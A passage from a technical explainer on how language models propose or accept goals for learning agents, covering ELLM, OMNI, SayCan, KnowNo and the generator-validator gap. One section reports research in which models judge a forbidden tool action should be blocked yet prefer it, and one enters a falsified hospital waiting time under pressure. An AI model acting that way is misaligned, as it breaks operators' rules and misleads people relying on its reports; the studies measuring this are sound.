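With yes/no acceptance, a rare goal gets the same attention as a common one, because the program puts every candidate to the model. If the list contains a share l of the worthwhile goals, and the model recognises a share r of those, then

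coverage = l × r

With a complete list of goals and ELLM's best recognition rate in Housekeep, 87.5%, yes/no acceptance would reach 87.5% coverage. Open-ended generation would need about 1,770 suggestions to match that in the invented game. It would need about 530 to match the coverage at ELLM's worst recognition rate, 50%.

Repeating the yes/no method improves neither r nor l, whereas generation keeps finding new goals as long as the program keeps sampling. A lower threshold can raise r, but nothing in the method can raise l. For example, a yes/no program in LMA3's kitchen, given the 69 goals, could not have accepted "waste food", which was not among them.

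### The price of asking about everything

If K is the number of candidates and S the number of different situations, the program needs

K × S queries for yes/no acceptance, and S queries for open-ended generation with one query per situation

The table applies this to Crafter's nominal 260 actions and to a list of 10,000 candidates. The assumed run length is five million steps, and the assumed query time is 0.02 seconds, the speed in ELLM's experiments. The figure of 5,000 different captions is invented.

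| | Generation | Yes/no, 260 candidates | Yes/no, 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New queries at every step | 5 million (just over a day) | 1.3 billion (10 months) | 50 billion (32 years) |
| Stored answers, 5,000 different captions | 5,000 (under 2 minutes) | 1.3 million (7 hours) | 50 million (12 days) |
| Stored answers, question leaves out the situation | 1 | 260 (5 seconds) | 10,000 (3 minutes) |

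The times are rough estimates. Answering a yes/no question takes less computation than writing a list, and running many queries at once saves time but not money. The rows differ so much that this hardly matters. Storing the answers makes yes/no acceptance practical for a short list, and leaving out the situation, as in Housekeep, makes it practical for a long one. Du and colleagues warn that frequent queries to very large models may take too much time and money in some environments. This applies far more to a method that asks about every goal on a list in every situation.

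The easiest way to reduce the number of model queries is to skip candidates that the program can rule out itself, such as attacking a cow when none is in view. If the list is still too long, designers have three other options.

**Several candidates per prompt.** Putting 100 candidates in each prompt reduces the queries needed for 10,000 candidates from 10,000 to 100 per situation. But the answers are no longer independent, because each one can depend on the earlier ones. The model may repeat a pattern, and changing the order of the list may change the result. The program also has to read the log-probabilities at 100 places in the reply instead of one.

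Asking about groups of goals first can reduce the number of queries. Suppose the 10,000 candidates pair 100 objects with 100 places. A designer could sort the objects into ten kinds of ten, and the places likewise, then have the program ask about the 100 pairs of kinds, for example whether food belongs in bathroom furniture. If the model accepts 15 of them, the program asks about the 15 × 100 = 1,500 goals they contain, for a total of 1,600 queries. But rejecting a pair of kinds discards all 100 of its goals, including any good ones. A good goal must also pass twice, so if the model recognises 90% of good goals at each stage and its errors are independent, 81% get through.

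**A small classifier.** The program asks the language model about a sample of 1,000 candidates, for example, and trains a small network to predict the answers from the goals' vectors. The network can then judge the other 9,000 with very little compute. Colas and colleagues suggest something similar for LMA3, with smaller models replacing ChatGPT as the judge of success. The classifier will reproduce the language model's mistakes and add its own. If only 1% of the candidates are good, the sample will contain about ten good ones, which is very little training data.

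### Sorting 1,128 tasks with OMNI

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) puts many candidates in each prompt. Its agent plays a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies and receives one task at a time from a fixed set of 1,128. Fifteen tasks are "interesting", such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. Ninety are "boring" repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. The other 1,023 represent extremely challenging tasks, and the agent always fails them.

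OMNI decides how often to practise each task by multiplying two numbers. The first depends on the agent's learning progress. The second is 1 if GPT-3 considers the task interesting and 0.001 if it considers it boring. The program sorts the tasks as follows:

1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and adds it to the interesting set.
2. It tells GPT-3 that the agent can do the tasks in that set, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting.
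3. It moves the tasks marked "False" to the boring set and starts again, until no tasks are left.

If "collect wood" comes first, GPT-3 should reject collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and the next task might be placing a table. GPT-3 writes "True" or "False" for each task, so the program doesn't compare log-probabilities, but the method has the same basic structure as yes/no acceptance. One useful difference is that an answer can change as the agent improves, because whether a task is worthwhile depends on what the agent can already do. Zhang and colleagues stored the answers and reused them across runs.

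They compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with using learning progress alone. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians of ten runs of 100 million steps:

| How the program chooses tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
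| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Choosing tasks at random wasted about nine-tenths of the practice on impossible tasks. Choosing them by learning progress avoided those but spent time on repetitive tasks. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it seldom practised them. This is presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect seven pieces. OMNI did about as well as a version in which the researchers sorted the tasks by hand.

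These results make the judging look easier than it would usually be. The language model only had to handle the 90 repeats, because learning progress already filters out tasks at which the agent always fails. The three worked examples in the prompt also showed the model the pattern. In one, the agent can collect wood, and the answers for collecting two or three pieces are "False".

A harder test added synonyms, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" were separate tasks. GPT-3 rejected the synonyms as boring, which would be sensible for a person. But this agent received its tasks as bare sets of words and couldn't tell that the two meant the same. It learned 307 tasks, only slightly more than the 302 with learning progress alone and well below the 389 with hand-sorting. When the researchers explained this limitation in the prompt, the agent learned 393.

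The weight of 0.001 makes such mistakes less serious, because the agent still occasionally practises a rejected task. ELLM gave no reward for a rejected goal.

For a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new tasks instead of using a list. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when a program added random tasks and used learning progress to choose among them. A successor called OMNI-EPIC extended the approach of having a language model write tasks.

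### Thousands of accepted goals still need an order

A list of accepted goals does not determine which one the agent should practise next. OMNI used learning progress to help choose, which required testing the agent on the tasks at regular intervals. MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, does not need those tests.

Its test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which an agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. A goal combines an instruction with the objects present, which gives about 20 million goals. Most are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion if there is no water to grow plants. The researchers sampled 25,000 goals in the same proportions as the full set: 80% impossible, 16% picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore.

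Choosing goals at random would work very badly here, because an agent would get impossible goals in 400,000 of 500,000 episodes and the goal of growing carnivores in only about 500. Testing every goal once every 1,000 episodes would add 12.5 million test episodes.

MAGELLAN instead trains a language model, with a small network on top, to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. Each attempt at one goal also changes the prediction for goals with similar meanings. If C_t(g) is the current prediction for goal g and C_{t−N}(g) an earlier one, the estimated learning progress is

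|C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

The absolute value means that goals the agent is forgetting also count. The program chooses most goals in proportion to this number and the rest at random.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. A version that tracked each goal separately never mastered carnivore goals, the rarest kind. MAGELLAN's predictions also carried over to goals the agent had never practised, with an average error of 0.11 overall and 0.30 for carnivore goals.

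One method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it relied on experts to sort the goals by kind and put the impossible ones in a single group. The agent could then ignore 80% of the goals almost at once. Yes/no acceptance might give some of that help without an expert. If the model were as accurate as in Housekeep's first task, it would accept about 4,290 of the 5,000 possible goals and 1,240 of the 20,000 impossible ones. The agent would have about 5,500 goals instead of 25,000, but only about 21 of them would involve carnivores. It would still have to learn to grow plants and herbivores first, and the yes/no answers don't show that order.

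## Does a model accept the goals it proposes?

A model may write a goal in open-ended generation and then answer "No" when asked whether the agent should pursue it. It may also answer "Yes" to a goal that it would hardly ever write. Researchers call this disagreement the generator-validator gap, where the generator is the model answering an open question and the validator is the same model answering yes or no.

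### Four cases

Suppose a program asks a model 100 times to name one job for a tidying robot, then asks yes or no about four candidate goals. The numbers are invented, and q(g) is the rescaled probability of "Yes":

| Goal | Times proposed, of 100 | q(g) | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the book on the shelf | 31 | 0.95 | Proposed and accepted |
| Put the candle on the radiator | 4 | 0.12 | Proposed but rejected |
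| Put the spare fuse in the tool drawer | 0 | 0.91 | Accepted but never proposed |
| Put the vase in the oven | 0 | 0.02 | Neither |

An agent trained by open-ended generation would practise putting the candle on the radiator but never the goal involving the fuse. With yes/no acceptance, it would practise the fuse goal and never the candle goal, provided both were on the list.

The candle result looks like a contradiction, but the fuse result may not be one, because the program prompted for one job at a time and a person would also think of books before fuses. A mismatch also doesn't show which answer is wrong, since a model that tends to answer "no" will reject some of its own good suggestions.

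### Counting contradictions

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an early measure of the gap. It reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT gave the right answer to 7 + 8 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

A model that called every answer correct would endorse 100% of its own answers, so Li and colleagues measured consistency in two other ways. For some tasks, they asked the model for both right and wrong answers, then checked whether its later verdict on each matched what they had asked for. For others, they showed the model its own answer and an alternative, in random order, and checked whether it picked its own. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

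GPT-4's answers and its verdicts on them agreed 76% of the time on average. The rate was 95% on trivia questions but only 62% when the model had to change one number in an equation to reach a given result. Training a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, on only the cases where its answer and verdict agreed raised its rate of agreement from 60% to 93%. Its answers and verdicts also became more accurate, although the training used no correctness labels.

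These scores are for models from 2023, and the measure has a flaw that would affect any model. It counts a model as inconsistent if the model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and then calls it right. The measure also covers only answers that the model wrote. Applied to goals, it could detect those that the model proposes and then rejects, but it would miss any that the model would accept but doesn't propose.

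### Scoring every candidate

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard. They score every candidate answer twice, whether or not the model would write it, and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. One score is the yes/no log-odds, summed over spellings. The other is the generator log-odds,

G = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability of the answer's first token after an open prompt. The gap is small if the Pearson correlation between the two scores is close to 1, which would mean that the points lie almost on a rising straight line. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation.

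Two of their examples, from the small model Gemma-2-2B, illustrate the two kinds of mismatch. The model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" is a fairly improbable continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", ranking 554th among all the examples in the test. Conversely, "fruit" is the most probable continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, yet the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

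The correlations for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Task | All candidates | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category words (a bee is an insect) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Substitutes for a word in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – |
| Trivia questions | – | 0.19 | – |

The last two tasks had only correct answers, so they have no overall figure.

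The overall figures flatter the agreement because they mix correct and incorrect answers. If both prompts give correct answers high scores and incorrect ones low scores, the correlation will be high even if the two prompts agree on nothing else. These six invented goals show an extreme case:

| Goal | Generator log-odds | Yes/no log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Good 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Good 3 | −4 | 3 |
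| Bad 1 | −8 | −3 |
| Bad 2 | −9 | −1 |
| Bad 3 | −10 | −3 |

The correlation over all six goals is 0.89, but it is exactly 0 among the good goals and 0 among the bad ones. Knowing how readily the model proposes a good goal would not help predict how firmly it accepts that goal.

Either score would do here if the program only needs to separate good goals from bad ones. But if it has time for only the best few goals, the two methods could give it quite different ones.

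### Rare answers and rejected answers

In the poodle example, "mammal" can be improbable without being wrong, because most people would finish the sentence with "dog". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, makes this objection to the 2025 measure. A model asked for an example of a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", but a good validator should accept both.

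Their correction compares the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one:

corrected score = ln p(answer | asked for a correct one) − ln p(answer | asked for an incorrect one)

The justification starts from an idealised speaker who never says anything they believe to be the wrong kind of answer. Suppose this speaker is 90% sure that the book belongs on the shelf and also 90% sure that the fuse belongs in the tool drawer. Books come to mind easily, so the speaker mentions the book 30% of the time when it fits the request, but mentions the fuse only 0.1% of the time. If that readiness is the same for both requests, the probabilities are:

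| | Asked for a good goal | Asked for a bad goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book on the shelf | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 | 9 |
| Fuse in the tool drawer | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 9 |

The speaker proposes the book 300 times as often as the fuse, but the ratio is 9 for both because frequency cancels out, leaving the odds that each is a good goal (0.9 to 0.1). In a real model, frequency may not cancel completely, because how readily the model mentions something can differ between the two requests, and models get little training in giving wrong answers on purpose. A version of the correction that takes less compute subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no prompt.

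Rodriguez and colleagues tried both on models that had received no special training. The correlations with the yes/no log-odds were:

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected with a request for a wrong answer | Corrected without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Writing text to exact instructions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

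Part of the apparent gap therefore came from comparing common answers with rare ones. Even the best correction left the correlation at 0.5 or below, and for Python functions the version that needs less compute lowered it.

### What it costs to close the gap

RankAlign is also the name of a training method. The program takes two questions with an answer to each. If the generator gives one answer a clearly higher log-probability than the other, training makes "Yes" more probable for that answer. With w for the pair with the more probable answer and l for the other, the method minimises

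−ln σ( β [ ln p(Yes | w) − ln p(Yes | l) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how sensitive the training is to the difference.

This raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. For category words, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 overall, and to almost 0.9 within correct and incorrect answers separately, while the AUROC of its yes/no answers fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94. On a reworded pair of prompts, the trained model's correlation reached only 0.77, compared with 0.54 before training.

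The losses were much larger on trivia questions. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the share whose first token was among the model's 100 most probable fell from 89% to 45%. The Llama models in the study lost little of their ability to produce answers, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

This training teaches the validator to copy the generator's ranking, including its preference for common answers, without taking into account whether those answers are true. Applied to goals, it could close the gap between the generator and the validator on the fuse by teaching the model to reject it.

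In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues trained in the other direction, so that the generator's corrected scores follow the yes/no answers, and added some labelled examples. On Python functions, the correlation for Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the AUROC of the generator scores rose from 0.73 to 0.94, without making the yes/no answers less accurate. But they scored fixed sets of candidates, so they did not show that the model's first choice improves when it writes freely, which is what matters for open-ended generation.

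### How the gap arises, and what happens after an update

Researchers can't easily find out why a model recognises something it doesn't produce, because nobody outside the developer knows how often the training data mentioned it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. They then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. The training data contained none of these questions.

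The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a while, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers usually watch, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

In a second phase, the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. In a third phase, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models began giving the new answer, but they accepted both the new and old answers when asked yes-or-no questions. They had read many sentences containing the new answer, but none stating that the old one was now wrong.

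Davidson and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on facts that people write about more or less often: share index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They found the same pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. (Guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right but almost no exact scores, so verification has a higher baseline.) More reasoning did not eliminate the gap between generation and verification.

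They also asked about the weekly Billboard song chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the same position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. This resembles the old answers that survived the update, although the models would make the same error if they confused neighbouring weeks.

These experiments tested facts, so the claims below about goals are inferences. Yes/no questions may recover worthwhile goals that appeared too rarely in a model's training data for the model to propose them. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe in Crafter, but it might have accepted the goal if Du and colleagues had asked about it. Yes/no questions may also retain outdated goals. Suppose a new version of a game makes bread from flour instead of wheat. A model trained further on the new rules might propose only "collect flour" but also accept "collect wheat", so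 the agent would practise both. Unlike contradictory facts, an old goal and a new one can both be good, so accepting both isn't always a mistake.

The validator is not always the better judge, either. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models assess answers to very hard exam questions. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly, and 65% of its judgments of other models' answers were correct. It would have scored about 80% by rejecting every answer, because most of them were wrong.

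With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted about 445 of 500 answers, of which about 65 were correct. Models also tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. If the same happens with goals, a model could accept nearly everything it proposes, and the gap between proposed and accepted goals would look small because the same mistake affects both the proposal and the yes/no answer.

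### From judgements to actions

A goal leads to action, so the nearest evidence may come from tests that compare what a model judges to be right with what it does as an agent. Plans are the easiest to check, because each step has stated conditions. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prompts a model to verify the conditions for every action in a proposed plan and judge the whole plan. A goal such as storing a fuse in a drawer has no comparable list of conditions that would make it worthwhile.

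In tests, models' stated values often conflict with the actions they choose or the dialogue they write. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with values such as equality or social power in various countries and situations. They separately asked each model to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For GPT-4o mini, the most consistent of the seven on their main measure, the two answers conflicted in about 15% of cases. Both answers were choices from a list, so the mismatch can't come from the difficulty of writing freely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with dialogue the models wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found a consistent mismatch even when the models reasoned explicitly.

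*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used log-probabilities to measure both a model's judgement of an action and its preference for that action, which makes the test especially close to yes/no acceptance. It gave three models 60 situations in which a software tool would work but the rules forbade using it. One prompt compared the probabilities of "ALLOW" and "BLOCK", and another scored the forbidden action against the alternatives. Qwen3-32B judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of the 60 cases, Mistral Small in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. Some of this may reflect how common the wording of the forbidden action is, because the second prompt used candidate scoring. Adding the word "BLOCK" to the prompt strongly shifted the preference for the action, so a judgement can have more influence once it is part of the text.

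In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three plain examples of this failure. In each, an agent in a grid of walls and doors chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. They offer these as illustrations, not as a failure rate.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how often such contradictions occur and what affects them. In one scenario, a hospital's average waiting time is thirty-eight minutes. Unless it is below thirty, the hospital will lose a bonus and an employee called Dana may lose her job. OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

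In 19% of such scenarios, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% without the pressure. These rates exaggerate how common the problem is, because Reblitz-Richardson kept only scenarios in which the model took the wrong action at least some of the time. The difference between the two rates is barely distinguishable from chance, though a more sensitive comparison of log-probabilities showed a clearer effect. The model reasoned before judging but had to act at once, which probably explains much of the mismatch between its judgements and actions without pressure. Having it reason about the stakes before acting brought its actions closer to its judgements.

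Three of the five models in the study showed no detectable gap from pressure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, started from the same pretrained weights, but only Meta's model showed a gap. A gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of a gap in another, even when they share their pretraining.

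## Which does better on the same task, and can the two be combined?

Du and colleagues never ran the two methods on the same task and used a different language model for each, so their results can't show which gives better goals.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from robotics. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a system in which a language model directs a robot in an office kitchen. The team gave one model the same 101 instructions and obtained the robot's steps both by free generation and by scoring a fixed list.

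### One model and 101 instructions

The robot has trained skills with short names, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". A person gives an instruction, for example to bring something that will clean up a spill, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, has to turn it into a sequence of skills. Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Candidate scoring:** The program computes the probability of each skill's name as the next step of the plan and picks the most probable. It adds that step to the prompt and repeats until "done" wins.
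- **Free generation:** The model writes the plan in its own words. The program then replaces each step with the skill whose name is closest in meaning, measured by cosine similarity.
- **SayCan:** The program multiplies each skill's score by an estimate of the chance that the robot could carry it out at that moment, and picks the largest product.

A plan counted as correct if at least two of three human raters thought it would achieve the instruction.

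| Kind of instruction | Number | Candidate scoring | Free generation | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Indirect nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 53% | 53% | 67% |
| Indirect verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Different starting situations | 11 | 18% | 36% | 64% |
| Requests written by members of the public | 15 | 67% | 80% | 87% |
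| Many steps | 15 | 67% | 60% | 73% |
| All | 101 | 67% | 74% | 84% |

Free generation beat candidate scoring in five of the seven groups, but the overall gap is only 7 instructions out of 101. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. In a group of 15, one instruction changes the score by almost 7 percentage points. SayCan's lead of 17 instructions over plain scoring is much harder to attribute to chance.

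The starting situations account for 5 of those 17. In these, the robot might already be holding the can or standing at the counter, but the prompt doesn't mention it. A fact missing from the prompt can't affect either scoring or generation, whereas the estimate of what the robot can do comes from its camera and sensors.

The 67% is a result for candidate scoring, which always picks exactly one skill, even if all of them are poor. It should not be read as a result for yes/no acceptance, which could accept several skills or none. Candidate scores also depend on how the skills are worded, and Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", can cause problems. The task is different too, because the robot has an instruction from a person and its model only has to find steps that serve it, whereas the model in ELLM has to decide what is worth doing.

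### Why a score can be multiplied

SayCan's formula treats the two numbers as probabilities of separate things:

p(the skill makes progress) ∝ p(name of the skill | instruction) × p(success | situation, skill)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that the probability of a skill's name is the probability that the skill is the right one. The second assumption is rough, for the reasons just given.

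Suppose a person asks for an apple and none is in view. These numbers are invented:

| Next step | Probability of the name | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives "pick up the apple" the highest score, but the robot can't perform that step. Multiplying each step's score by its feasibility moves "find an apple" to the top. With free generation, the program would receive only the words "pick up the apple". It could work out that the step would probably fail, but it would have no scores for the alternatives. Ahn and colleagues conclude that free text can't be combined with feasibility in this way.

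That is true of a single answer, but a program could also ask repeatedly and keep each suggestion with a probability equal to its chance of success. The suggestions it kept would then appear in proportion to the products in the table, though this would require many more queries.

The feasibility estimates were partly set by hand. For picking things up, they came from a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers rescaled its output so that anything below 0.2 counted as impossible and anything above 0.5 as certain. They assumed that putting an object down always works and gave "done" a fixed value of 0.1. Errors in these estimates caused 35% of the failed plans, and language model errors caused the other 65%. Many of the language model errors came from stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects.

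The combination helped a weaker model more. With FLAN, an older Google model, free generation got 43% of the plans right and SayCan got 70%, a gain of 27 points compared with PaLM's 10. For the different starting situations, FLAN went from 0% to 64%, the same as PaLM. SayCan differs from free generation in two ways in these comparisons: it scores the skills and accounts for feasibility.

*HERAKLES* (2025) uses a similar combination but replaces the product with a cut-off. It first removes every subgoal that the agent is unlikely to achieve from its current state, then chooses among the rest in proportion to the probability of their text. High text probability therefore cannot make up for a subgoal being infeasible, but a subgoal just below the cut-off has no chance of being chosen.

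A yes/no score can be multiplied in the same way, and its rescaled probability q(g) arguably fits the formula better, because it is meant to rate the goal rather than its name. The other factor in SayCan's product is the chance of success, which suits SayCan because it needs steps that will succeed now. But an agent in training also needs goals at which it still fails, and multiplying by its current success rate would lower the scores of those goals. OMNI avoids this by using learning progress instead.

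### Writing an explanation before scoring

Plain SayCan struggled with negation. Asked for a snack that isn't an apple, the model may give a high score to the apple, presumably because the word is in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues got better results by having the model write freely before it scored anything:

1. The model reads the instruction and writes a short explanation of what the person wants.
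2. The program adds the explanation to the prompt.
3. The program scores the skills as before.

When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the scores then favoured finding a lime soda. The model reasoned by generating text, and scoring limited the answer to the robot's skills.

The evidence is a few successful examples, with no success rate. The new prompt also listed every object in the kitchen, which the ordinary one did not, and one of its worked examples was a request for something that isn't a fruit. Some of the improvement may come from those additions.

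### Writing options, then choosing a letter

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, combined the methods more closely. Their system, KnowNo, has the model write the candidates itself:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different possible next steps.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
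3. The program asks which option is correct and reads the probabilities of the letters A to E as the next token.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Every option is now a single letter, so long descriptions are no longer at a disadvantage. Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters by using three kinds of score on the same generated options, with the same target of 85% success. The figures are the share of cases in which the robot had to ask for help:

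| What the instruction left unclear | Letter | Whole sentence | Sentence, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Which position | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| How many objects | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Answering with a letter did better throughout than scoring whole sentences, and adjusting the sentence scores for length did not help. So length can't be the whole explanation, and asking the model directly about the options may produce better judgements. This is another reason to think SayCan's 67% could understate what one-token answers can do.

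Choosing among lettered options still differs from yes/no acceptance, because the options' probabilities must sum to 1. If a vase would look equally good in three places, each place can get at most about a third, but with separate yes/no questions, "Yes" could get a high probability for all three.

### A threshold with a guarantee

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε and collects N scenarios with known correct answers. For each one, the program computes

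κ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option)

A high κ means the model had little confidence in the right answer. The program sorts the κ values from low to high and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as κ*. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − κ*.

Suppose there are nine labelled scenarios, in which the model gave the correct option these probabilities:

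0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

The values of κ are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. For ε = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so κ* is the eighth value, 0.70, and the threshold is 0.30. If the options in a new scenario have probabilities of 0.82, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, only one passes and the robot acts. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, two pass and the robot asks.

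The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It has an 80% chance of falling in the first eight, in which case the correct option passes. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated or even sensible. A bad model only makes the threshold low, so many options pass and the robot asks constantly.

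The 80% is an average over the sets of labelled scenarios the designer might have collected, and the rate for a particular set of nine could be far from it. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a slightly stricter setting so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets. Labelling the scenarios took an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences of decisions.

They then tested KnowNo on real robots with deliberately ambiguous instructions. A simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a fixed level, served as the comparison. They tuned it to produce about as many correct plans as KnowNo:

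| Task | Method | Correct plans | Decisions that needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | KnowNo | 76% | 58% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 0% |
| Fetching and disposing of things in a kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets, 75% and 85%. The researchers also tested it with GPT-3.5 in place of Google's PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever they stood for. Plans in the kitchen task were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

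In another comparison, closer to yes/no acceptance, the model wrote one action and then labelled itself "Certain" or "Uncertain". This worked well at some success rates, but a written label has no threshold for a designer to adjust.

Conformal prediction could also set the threshold for yes/no acceptance. Suppose a designer labels 19 good goals, drawn at random from the good ones, and wants to keep 90% of all good goals. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th-highest log-odds, which is the second-lowest of the 19. A new good goal then has at least a 90% chance of acceptance. The guarantee doesn't cover bad goals, so any number of them may also pass.

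### A second opinion on every new task

KnowNo judges a few options for an instruction that a person has given. OMNI-EPIC applies the same idea to an agent without instructions, whose tasks can be anything that a simulator can run. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe this cycle:

1. A language model reads a selection of earlier tasks, including some that the agent failed to learn, and describes a new one that should be interesting and learnable.
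2. A language model writes the program code for the task, including the simulated world and the reward.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and decides whether it is interestingly new. If not, the program discards it.
4. An agent trains on the task, and the program records whether it succeeded.

The extra judgement is there because the model that writes the tasks sees only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task from the rest. Faldor and colleagues also argue that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing one.

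The filter seems to have removed few tasks. In the only training run with reported figures, it discarded 1 of 23 tasks. The agent learned 16 of the remaining 22 and failed at 6.

Faldor and colleagues also ran a version without any judgement of interest, and its tasks were significantly less varied. But that version lacked both the filter and the request for interesting tasks in the writer's prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Because the filter rejected only about 4% of tasks, most of the benefit probably came from the prompt.

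### Weighing proposals by a judgement

A formula covers all these ways of filtering what a generator produces. Let P(g) be the probability that the model proposes goal g, and V(g) a validator's probability that the goal is worthwhile, such as the rescaled yes/no probability. The goals that survive have probabilities

P*(g) ∝ P(g) · V(g)^α

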